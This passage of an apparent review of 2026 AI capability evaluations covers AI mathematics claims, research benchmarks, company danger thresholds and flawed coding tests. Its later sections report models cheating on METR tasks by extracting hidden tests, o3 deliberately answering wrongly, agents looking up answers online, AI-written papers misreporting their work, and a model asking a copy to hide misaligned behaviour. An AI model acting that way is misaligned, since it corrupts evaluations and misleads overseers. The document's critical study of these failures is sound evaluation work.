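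Lean guarantees that these five proofs are correct, and Astra had no human guidance, but the proofs' novelty and significance still require judgement. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a small change to known methods, missed by everyone, may solve even a famous problem, and that experts have not yet fully digested the proofs.

### Which of the 2026 claims can people rely on?

Most announced results come from outside controlled tests. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, Tao complained that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without a record of the failures, nobody can work out how often a system succeeds.

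Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, surveyed 32,944 mathematics papers posted online between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors said that AI had made a substantive contribution, such as constructing part of a proof. Jin and colleagues found 717 records of named open problems in these papers and labelled 510 (71%) as fully resolved, 329 by proof and 181 by disproof.

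The 71% is based on unverified claims. A language model assigned the labels from what the authors wrote, and nobody checked the mathematics. People whose attempts failed also had less reason to post a paper. Some labels look wrong. The list of resolved "open problems" includes the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem and the Grothendieck vanishing theorem, which mathematicians proved many decades ago, so those papers probably contain new computer-checked versions of known results. The list also includes two papers that disprove the sum-product conjecture, at least one of them for the real numbers. FrontierMath Erdős still lists the whole-number version as open.

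The best-known claims of 2026 have very different kinds of support. Liu describes their status as of November:

| Claim | Support | Remaining doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture (OpenAI, May) | Nine mathematicians verified and explained it | None reported |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Alpöge with Claude, July) | A proof assistant verified it within a day | Experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which is still open |
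| Ten results from Astra (OpenAI, August) | Lean proofs for all ten | Researchers raised the possibility that key ideas came from their unpublished work |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | A Lean proof of about 230,000 lines | Disputes over credit and over whether the Lean statement matches the informal one |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | Mixed | About half had no verification at release |
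| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | A Lean library of about 600,000 lines | No independent check, and the numerical part is unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November) | Lean code of reportedly about 17 million lines | Specialists have only a short explanatory note to work from |

The unit-distance result does well on all four tests. The AI disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, using an unexpected construction from number theory. Many mathematicians think the result would merit publication in one of the field's top journals. Bloom, one of the nine reviewers, calls this and two other AI solutions a watershed.

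The two Navier–Stokes claims are easy to confuse. The equations describe how fluids flow, and a Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop an infinite value in finite time. OpenAI's result allows an outside force to act on the fluid, so it addresses a different problem. The claim by Buckmaster and Alpöge removes the force and so concerns the prize problem, but it has less independent support. A large Lean library can't establish the result while part of the argument is missing.

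OpenAI's 722 manuscripts cover 372 families of results and came from about 4,000 attempted problems. Disclosing the number of attempts is good practice, but dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate, because a family of results is not the same as a problem and many of the results may be wrong. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also reports that a checking system his group helped to develop found mistakes in all eleven manuscripts it examined. That is worrying, but the mistakes may be minor, and eleven manuscripts are too few to estimate an error rate for all 722.

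Autonomy is hardest to judge when a mathematician works with the AI throughout. Some systems are designed for this, including the one in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), whose stated aim is to speed up mathematicians' work. The software around the model also affects the result. In one of Liu's cases, Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture even with expert guidance, but found one in 20 hours without help when it ran inside Pharos, a harness that organises many agents like a research group. Readers need a record of the prompts, tools and human suggestions to credit the right contributor.

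### What does mathematical ability imply about danger?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not use skill in mathematics to define their danger levels for biology or cyberattacks. It is still reasonable to ask whether a system that can settle open conjectures could also solve the hard problems in a harmful project.

The main reason for doubt is the cost of checking. Suppose each attempt costs g to generate and v to check, and succeeds with probability p. If the check is reliable, the average cost of a success is

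(g + v) / p

For Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, each attempt cost about $300 to generate (g), about 3% of attempts succeeded (p), and checking them cost almost nothing (v), so the average cost per success was about $10,000. If each check had required a $5,000 laboratory experiment, that average would have been about $180,000. Each success would also have taken 34 experiments on average, and every failed experiment takes time and gives an attacker another chance to make a mistake or attract attention.

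Most harmful projects have no automatic checker like Lean, and without one, many wrong answers can get through. Aletheia's AI verifier passed 212 responses, and more than two-thirds of those that people could grade were wrong. Trained mathematicians could tell which were right by reading them, but a novice could not do the same with plausible plans for making a pathogen.

This argument is weaker for tasks whose results are easy to check, such as finding software exploits, where the methods that find proofs may also work well. Astra is strong at both proofs and exploits, but that doesn't show that one ability produced the other. Cryptography is a more direct concern. Some widely used encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and anyone can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying. A fast factoring method would be a mathematical advance that is dangerous in itself.

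One of Astra's disproofs of #1 took 84 hours of work without human guidance. A system that can pursue a goal for that long has one of the abilities it would need to cause harm on its own. But Astra had two advantages that it would lack in a long attack on a defended network: Lean gave it immediate feedback on wrong steps, and nobody was trying to stop it.

How much evidence a mathematical result provides about danger therefore depends on the system that produced it. An impressive theorem from a general-purpose model such as Astra is a good reason to test the model's other abilities again, whereas one from a specialised system such as AlphaProof would provide no evidence about its abilities in biology or hacking.

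## Which tasks show a contribution to experimental science and AI research?

The four tests for a mathematical contribution (correctness, novelty, autonomy and significance) also apply in experimental science, but evaluators find them harder to use there. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but no program can confirm that a scientist ran the right experiment or drew the right conclusion from it. Evaluators have tried four kinds of task: rediscovering a published finding, beating a published method, explaining an unknown mechanism and working on an open problem. The benchmarks below run entirely on computers.

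### Rediscovering a published finding

Evaluators can compare an agent's conclusion with a published finding. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has 30 main tasks built from papers about how language models behave. The agent gets a research question and the datasets, but has to design the experiments, run them and write a conclusion. A language model then splits the conclusion into separate claims and compares them with the published ones.

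The score, called F1, combines the share of the agent's claims that are right with the share of the published claims that it found. If an agent makes five claims and two of them match two of the paper's four claims, the shares are 40% and 50%, which gives a score of 44. The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7. Most of the runs took place in August 2025, so this score is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

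One task was to find out whether a language model's medical predictions depend on the patient's race. The original researchers removed every sign of race from each clinical note, added back a single racial label and compared the predictions for different labels. Since nothing else in the note had changed, any difference had to come from the label. All four agents could write the code for the experiment, but they skipped the first step, which was the control needed to make the result meaningful, and added labels to notes that still contained clues about race. Two of them scored zero in every run, and none averaged more than 34.2.

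Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, got better results with newer models and a more elaborate harness called Station. In Station, six agents running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own research directions and publish findings for one another to read. Du and Chung divided three machine-learning papers into about ten findings each and withheld them from the agents, which had no web access. Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 15.4% for OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 with the same amount of experiment time.

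The models may have seen some of these papers in training. That probably doesn't explain Station's lead, because another system, AI Scientist-v2, ran on the same models and recovered only 14% to 21%.

Du and Chung worried that agents would drift towards easy questions and then argue that those questions were important. So they added a supervisor agent to hold the others to their chosen directions, and regular pauses in which agents consider whether their work would interest a human researcher. Without these additions, recovery on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%.

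Station did worst, at 41.9%, on a task about how neural networks remember earlier inputs. The agents often tried to improve the networks' memory when the question was how it worked.

People had already done part of the research by choosing the question, as with First Proof's lemmas. But rediscovery tests whether an agent can get from a question to a supported conclusion, which a score on a fixed metric doesn't show.

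### Beating a published method

Computer scientists often contribute by making an existing system faster or more accurate, and a program can measure whether they have succeeded. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) creates nearly all of its 48 tasks by taking the code released with a research paper and deleting the paper's main contribution. An agent has five hours to write a replacement. It can submit any number of versions and see each one's score on a development set. To pass, its final version has to beat the original code on every metric and every workload, including some the agent has never seen.

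To pass a task, an agent had to do better than published research by the measures that Mang and colleagues took from it. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the tasks, and none of the other 11 agents passed half. There were 16 tasks that no agent passed. The overall result is impressive, but each agent tried each task only once, so small differences between agents may be chance.

Those measures don't always identify the best work. One task involves private lookups, which let someone read a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it was. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 borrowed a technique from disk storage, replacing a long list of values in each reply with two checksums. This made lookups far smaller than in any other passing solution. Yet GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a much smaller saving, and the researchers noticed the checksum idea only when they read the code.

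A failed run can also contain an improvement. In a task on generating video, the replacement had to be at least 4% faster than the original while keeping three measures of image quality within narrow limits. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the original on every clip, and its output was, on average, closer to that of the full, slower calculation. It failed because two clips missed an image-quality limit. An engineer might well have kept it and worked on those two clips.

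Success on these tasks is good evidence of research engineering ability, but the tasks leave out much of what the original researchers did. Each task specifies which component to improve and how to measure improvement, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether that component is worth improving.

### Explaining an unknown mechanism

An accurate prediction doesn't always come with an explanation. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu et al., 2026) gave agents puzzling observations from six fields, including neuroscience, astrophysics and plasma physics, and let them experiment in simulators or on computer models. In one of the 26 tasks, the agent has to work out how ice flows in Antarctic ice shelves, then submit a written explanation and a program that makes predictions.

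Geng and colleagues first check whether the explanation violates basic assumptions of the field. They then measure how well the program predicts new data. They also use 306 yes-or-no questions to test whether the explanation leads to insights that experts consider important. For the ice shelves, one such insight is why ice deforms differently when compressed than when stretched.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insights supported | Tasks that failed the basic checks |
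|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The two agents almost matched the scientists at prediction but were far behind on insight. In a neuroscience task about foraging, for example, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between nerve cells until its model gave the target response, then presented the adjusted model as the mechanism. In a fusion task, Fable 5.1 identified one of its results as a possible numerical artefact but didn't run the experiment that would have settled the question.

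The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because some of the insight questions come from the scientists' own findings and the scientists didn't have to finish in four hours. But the AI judges could run further experiments in simulators to see what followed from an agent's explanation. Without the simulators, they credited Fable 5.1 with only 22.7% of the insights, which means that much of its score depended on work the judges did afterwards.

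The researchers also gave Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance on two tasks. The contribution of insights to its combined score rose by 32.5 percentage points on one task and 15.8 on the other, which means much of the difficulty was in knowing what to ask.

### Working on open problems

Open problems have no answer key, so for *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and specify what a good follow-up would have to achieve. About half of the 15 projects are exploratory. One is to find out how much hardware noise a method for quantum computers can tolerate before its results become useless.

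Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, with no time limit and up to five rounds to review and improve their work. A paper had to be honest, complete and good enough to meet the scientist's conditions. None of the 135 papers met all three requirements, and 114 failed on honesty. Common problems were code that didn't do what the paper described, numbers that contradicted the experimental records, and claims about work the agent had not done.

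Some of these failures came from poor checking, with no sign of intent to deceive. Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the program that launched its runs. It then built its completion check from the same incomplete list, so the check reported that all 41 runs had finished.

The zero is partly due to strict grading, because a paper had to satisfy every item on its checklists. In 128 cases, the agent did not supply all the required files and records, such as a time-stamped plan. If 90% of the items had been enough, GPT-6 Astra would have met the scientists' conditions for success in four of its 15 papers. But 83 of the 135 papers missed a scientific target, which is a more serious failure than a missing file.

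Newer models were also more honest. Astra passed every honesty item in 11 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol in six and Claude Opus 5.5 in four, while the other six agents never did. Astra judged the whole benchmark, including its own papers, so its lead may be smaller than it looks.

### Why did the original authors reject two AI-written papers?

Peer review at AI conferences is unreliable, so conference acceptances, which developers sometimes cite, are weak evidence that AI can do research. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. As in mathematics, developers can also announce their successes without reporting their failures.

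In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, then had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credits for computing hardware, and access to the open web.

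The first question was whether developers can break a language model's persona into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The agent had planned to explore for up to 42 hours but settled on an approach after five hours. It chose five traits itself: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it, which came close to measuring the training data.

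Late in the run, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. David Africa, an author of the original paper, found the choice of traits and data poorly justified and the writing so full of qualifications that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. He also saw little practical use for the method, since it was no better than the rival. He did find it interesting that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly.

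The second question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that uses the model's internal signals and goes off only when accuracy drops. It tried six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours and then argued in a paper that such signals don't help.

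Viet Nguyen, an author of the original TabPFN paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". In his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work, so its individual results may well have been right. But a few failed attempts can't show that no internal signal would work. The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's outputs, which Nguyen considered a copy of earlier methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones; guessing would score 0.5.

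| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The agents were much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. Until the papers were drafted, people had to step in only for a software bug and other logistics. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

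The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget left.

To check whether the earlier result was due to the model or harness, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with real changes, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, before properly testing its best idea. The researchers found no new contribution in its paper either.

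Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such research. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, the reviews are specific enough for other experts to judge. They are good evidence that these agents could do the engineering but not the research around it, though newer models might do better.

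### What changes when the target is given?

Anthropic has reported a much better result for its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that try to make other models behave as intended. The agents mitigated all ten of their target failures. In an earlier Anthropic project by Wen and colleagues, which Kirgis and colleagues include in their survey, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and did better than a limited human baseline.

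These successes are compatible with the two rejections, because an agent given a target failure has much less to decide than the persona and TabPFN agents did. It doesn't have to decide which failure matters or what would count as progress. If it can measure how often a model misbehaves, it can try many changes and keep those that lower the rate.

Ten out of ten is strong evidence that agents can do useful safety work on failures that people have already identified, but weak evidence that they would discover new ones. A failure that has been mitigated but not eliminated may also return in situations that nobody tested.

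### Why is AI research a danger category?

Developers treat skill at AI research as potentially dangerous because it could bring other dangerous abilities sooner, even though a faster training program hurts nobody by itself. Suppose a model able to help with biological weapons normally arrives a year after the first warning signs, and safeguards take six months to build and test. If AI triples the pace of progress, the model arrives after four months, before the safeguards are ready. Progress could also keep accelerating, with each model helping to build the next one faster.

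AI could speed up work on safeguards too, and Anthropic's alignment agents are a promising sign. But some safety work is hard to speed up, such as a laboratory trial with novices, which takes weeks however good the AI is. A model that helps to build its successor could also tamper with it, so the category covers harm from the model's own actions as well as from developing AI too quickly.

Anthropic has acted on this concern. Kirgis and colleagues report that it limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which is one reason they couldn't test the company's strongest model.

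The main disagreement is over which research skills matter. If progress depends on choosing good questions and recognising dead ends, the two rejected papers suggest that full automation was not close in mid-2026. If it depends mostly on improving scores on clear metrics, agents that pass more than half of the FrontierCS 2 tasks may already speed it up considerably. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development relies on each.

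### How do the companies set their thresholds?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have capability thresholds for AI research. Some are based on the work AI can do, and others on how fast research progresses as a result. The definitions below are from the companies' 2025 policies, which all three have since revised or begun to revise.

| | What work can AI do? | How fast is progress? |
|---|---|---|
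| OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | Lower level: all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Higher level: two years of progress, at the average rate for 2018–2024, in one year |
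| Google DeepMind | All the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

OpenAI's High level is the easiest of these to reach, since an assistant can be very useful without replacing anyone. Anthropic's lower level requires AI to do a junior researcher's whole job, including any parts it does badly. Google's automation level is harder still to reach because it covers whole teams. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching a threshold at Anthropic or Google.

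The speed thresholds are closer to the harm the companies fear but harder to use as warnings, because a company can't observe several months of faster progress until those months have passed. Tests of what AI can do give earlier warning, provided they include the parts of research that agents do badly. As of early October 2026, none of the three companies seems to have announced that a model had reached one of these thresholds.

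### Do the companies' internal figures show faster progress?

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This shows that Anthropic relies heavily on Claude, but not how much time Claude saved, because people still have to decide what the code should do and check that it works as intended. Some of the code may also be for tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

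Speed-ups to training code are easier to measure. An evaluator gives the AI a program that trains a small language model, then measures how much faster the AI can make it run. Kirgis and colleagues list an independent experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline at making a small model train quickly. But a large speed-up on one task can have little effect on a whole project.

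In a hypothetical 100-day research project, AI makes either the optimisation of the training code or all the programming ten times faster.

| Work | Days without AI | AI speeds up optimisation | AI speeds up all programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising the training code | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Other programming | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Waiting for experiments | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Choosing questions, designing tests and interpreting results | 30 | 30 | 30 |
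| **Total** | **100** | **91** | **73** |

A tenfold speed-up in optimisation makes the project only 1.1 times faster, and a tenfold speed-up in all programming makes it about 1.4 times faster. In general, if a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Even if programming took no time, the project would still need 70 days. Better training code could also shorten the wait for experiments. If it halved that wait, the last total would fall from 73 days to 53, which is still not quite twice as fast. The gain could be smaller in practice, because a company has probably already optimised the code for its most expensive experiments.

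Anthropic's index of work led by Claude is broader than either measure because it covers all of the company's AI research and development. The share rated as led by Claude was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

The 26% figure doesn't measure speed either. If it represented 26% of the time the work used to take, and Claude now did that part instantly, the formula would give an overall speed-up of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. The true effect could be larger if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, or smaller if people spend a lot of time correcting Claude's work.

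When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it said the model had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Saving a few weeks on one model would be valuable, but outsiders can't tell how long the work would otherwise have taken or whether the saving will recur.

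Anthropic's most relevant finding is that it has seen no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. A doubling is close to Anthropic's own speed threshold. The finding is consistent with the other figures, since Claude could write most of the code and lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace of research. Even without a doubling, the effect could still be substantial, since progress 1.5 times faster would fit eighteen months of work into a year.

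If progress doubled in a year when a company also bought far more chips and hired more researchers, it would be hard to estimate how much of the increase came from AI. The company could get better evidence from a randomised uplift trial of its own teams, comparing how long similar projects take with and without its newest model. The trial would miss gains that spread between teams, but it would measure time saved, which neither code share nor the index does.

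## What makes a capability score too high or too low?

Claims about AI research rely heavily on coding tests, which OpenAI also uses to track progress under its Preparedness Framework. In 2026 the company recommended against using SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks. It later withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, which it had suggested as a replacement. Both benchmarks had errors that could raise or lower scores. In a test for danger, a score that is too high can lead to unnecessary safeguards, while one that is too low can hide a dangerous ability.

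### Remembered answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed, then writes its own fix. It passes if the fixed code passes a set of hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

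- In 49, the tests insist on details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test fails any solution that lacks a function with a particular name, though the description never mentions the name.
- In 26, the tests check for things the description leaves out. One problem describes a single fault, but the tests cover three.
- The other seven have miscellaneous faults.

These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and faulty tests may explain much of that slowdown. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that were hard to pass, and faulty tests make problems harder to pass.

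The audit also found contamination. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised material. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

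Contamination can hide a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the problem description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from the release notes for a later version of the software. A model with the same programming skill but no memory of those notes would probably have failed. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 problems each model remembered, so its audit can't be used to correct any model's score.

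Developers can reduce contamination by password-protecting tests and adding a "canary string", a unique marker that makes it easier to filter the test out of training data. Private problems are safer, and so are open problems like those in FrontierMath Erdős, which have no published answer for a model to memorise.

SWE-Bench Pro seemed less contaminated, but its tests were no better. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones (27.4%), and human engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If the engineers' count is right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so at least 14.4 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks. With the lower count, it was at least 7.7 points. OpenAI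 now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks instead of adapting old code changes.

### How much does it help to find the answers online?

A model with web access can find a test's answers even if it never saw them in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using medical exam questions, which study websites and forums often reprint with the answers. They mainly used Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent that records every search and every page it reads. In one case, the agent was working through a diagnosis when it found the question on a study site and switched straight to the answer given there.

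On a test called MedMCQA, the agent found the answers to about 24% of the questions. How much this raises a score depends on how well the agent would have done anyway. If it finds the answers to a share c of the questions, gets a fraction q of those right, and would otherwise have got a fraction p right, its score rises by

c × (q − p)

The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the others. If the two groups are equally hard, the leaks added about 2.5 percentage points to its score of 87.3%. Without web access it scored 72.5%, so most of the benefit of searching seems to have come from ordinary research.

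Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another exam, MedQA. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so those pages can't have raised its score much. Even the 97% may be too high, because MedQA has been public since 2021 and could have been in the training data.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, citing a set of 149 very hard questions. That figure seems to come from comparing the agent's overall score of 24.8% with its score of 20.8% on questions where it never came near a benchmark site. However, the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points to its overall score.

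Leaked answers raise a score more when the test is hard. If a model that would otherwise get 10% of the questions right finds the answers to a fifth of all the questions, and gets 95% of that fifth right, its score rises by 17 points. An evaluator could easily mistake that for a large gain in ability.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents on nine benchmarks and inspected the records for four of them. They found that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of doing the task.

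To keep agents from finding test answers online, evaluators can block known sites or give every agent the same fixed collection of documents. Even a curated collection can contain the answers. Valyu, an agent that seems to rely on sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the answers to the MedQA sample, but its leakage rate was 78% on a test written from PubMed articles. Private questions avoid this problem as long as nobody publishes them.

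### Why did METR get three different results for GPT-5.6 Sol?

A model can also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR (2026) encountered this when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

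METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it obtained information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts the cheating attempts as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. Its 50% time horizon could therefore be below, at or above 16 hours. The same choice produced very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

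| Treatment of cheating | Success in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 3 of 6 | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 7 of 10 | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with software skills that it didn't use. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper limit of the estimate's range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, although the longest tasks take about a day. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes,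 with a much narrower range of 75 to 350 minutes.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This approach is reasonable, but the trend would be a poor guide to a model that had jumped ahead of it. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

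*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues against counting the cheating as success, because a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere and a shortcut may stop working after a small change to the environment. One could argue that it should still count, since finding an unexpected way to succeed is also an ability. For danger classifications, it makes sense to record this ability separately from the one the benchmark was meant to measure. A model that breaks into its grading software has shown some skill at finding security flaws, but not that it can finish a long programming task.

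METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators can state the rules more clearly. They can also fix flaws in the test and run it again, but they are unlikely to find every flaw in advance, especially as models get better at finding them.

### What makes scores too low?

Faulty test items can hide a lot of ability. τ-Bench Airline has 50 tasks in which an agent has to deal with a simulated airline customer, look up bookings and follow a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of them. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

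The researchers measured how often 13 agents succeeded at a task five times out of five. The average was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so agents consistently passed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks. Removing the faulty tasks may have raised the average partly because the researchers began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed. But they checked each fault by hand, and a team at Amazon independently flagged 20 of the 25 faulty tasks.

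Refusals also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cyber evaluation in which AISI underestimated models' abilities because some refused outright and others stopped working on the task. Stopping early is easy to mistake for inability. In the ABLE study of protein design, for example, Kimi K2's average score at generating variants doubled when the researchers excluded runs that stopped early. Evaluators can report refusals separately, as OpenAI did with its upper bounds for Astra, or test a version of the model that refuses less. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version it called "railfree".

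Weak elicitation, such as missing software, can make a score too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which the research organisation Transluce raised performance on a cyber evaluation by 10% just by installing packages that the agent needed. Instructions can also lower scores. Kapoor and colleagues found that one benchmark told agents not to guess, so some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld answers even after finding the right information.

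Giving a model more resources doesn't always fix this. The harness and token budget can greatly change results, but Kapoor and colleagues found that setting models to reason for longer reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons. Evaluators therefore need to try several set-ups, as Kirgis and colleagues did when they repeated one of their AI research projects with a different model and harness.

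A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues report that Apollo Research's tests found instances of OpenAI's o3 answering science questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. In its reasoning, o3 wrote that it "should intentionally answer incorrectly". Kirgis and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how much it lowered o3's score, so the case shows only that a model can sandbag.

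The pattern of mistakes can suggest that a model is underperforming, because a model using its full ability should usually do better on easy questions than on hard ones. Evaluators can also train the model further on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. But a jump could mean either that the model had been underperforming or that it learned something new from the training.

### Do models know when they are being tested?

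Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It can distort results in both directions, since a model that recognises a test might hide an ability, look for a way to cheat, or behave better than in ordinary use.

Some of the strongest evidence from 2026 that models reason about tests, and sometimes act on that reasoning, comes from the same evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts to get another copy to conceal evidence of misaligned behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also seem to have been trying to work out how their evaluation was scored. None of this shows that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately lowered its scores, and METR doesn't estimate how much awareness changed the results.

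METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the model's cheating and concealment were so visible. It argues that OpenAI would probably also detect more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring and its decision not to train the model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning, since such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions.

This argument assumes that a model would be equally clumsy at hiding more serious behaviour. It also makes improvement hard to recognise, because a new model that cheats much less may be either better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR says that telling these apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. A lower rate of observed cheating is therefore weak evidence of safety by itself.

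### What can transcript review detect?

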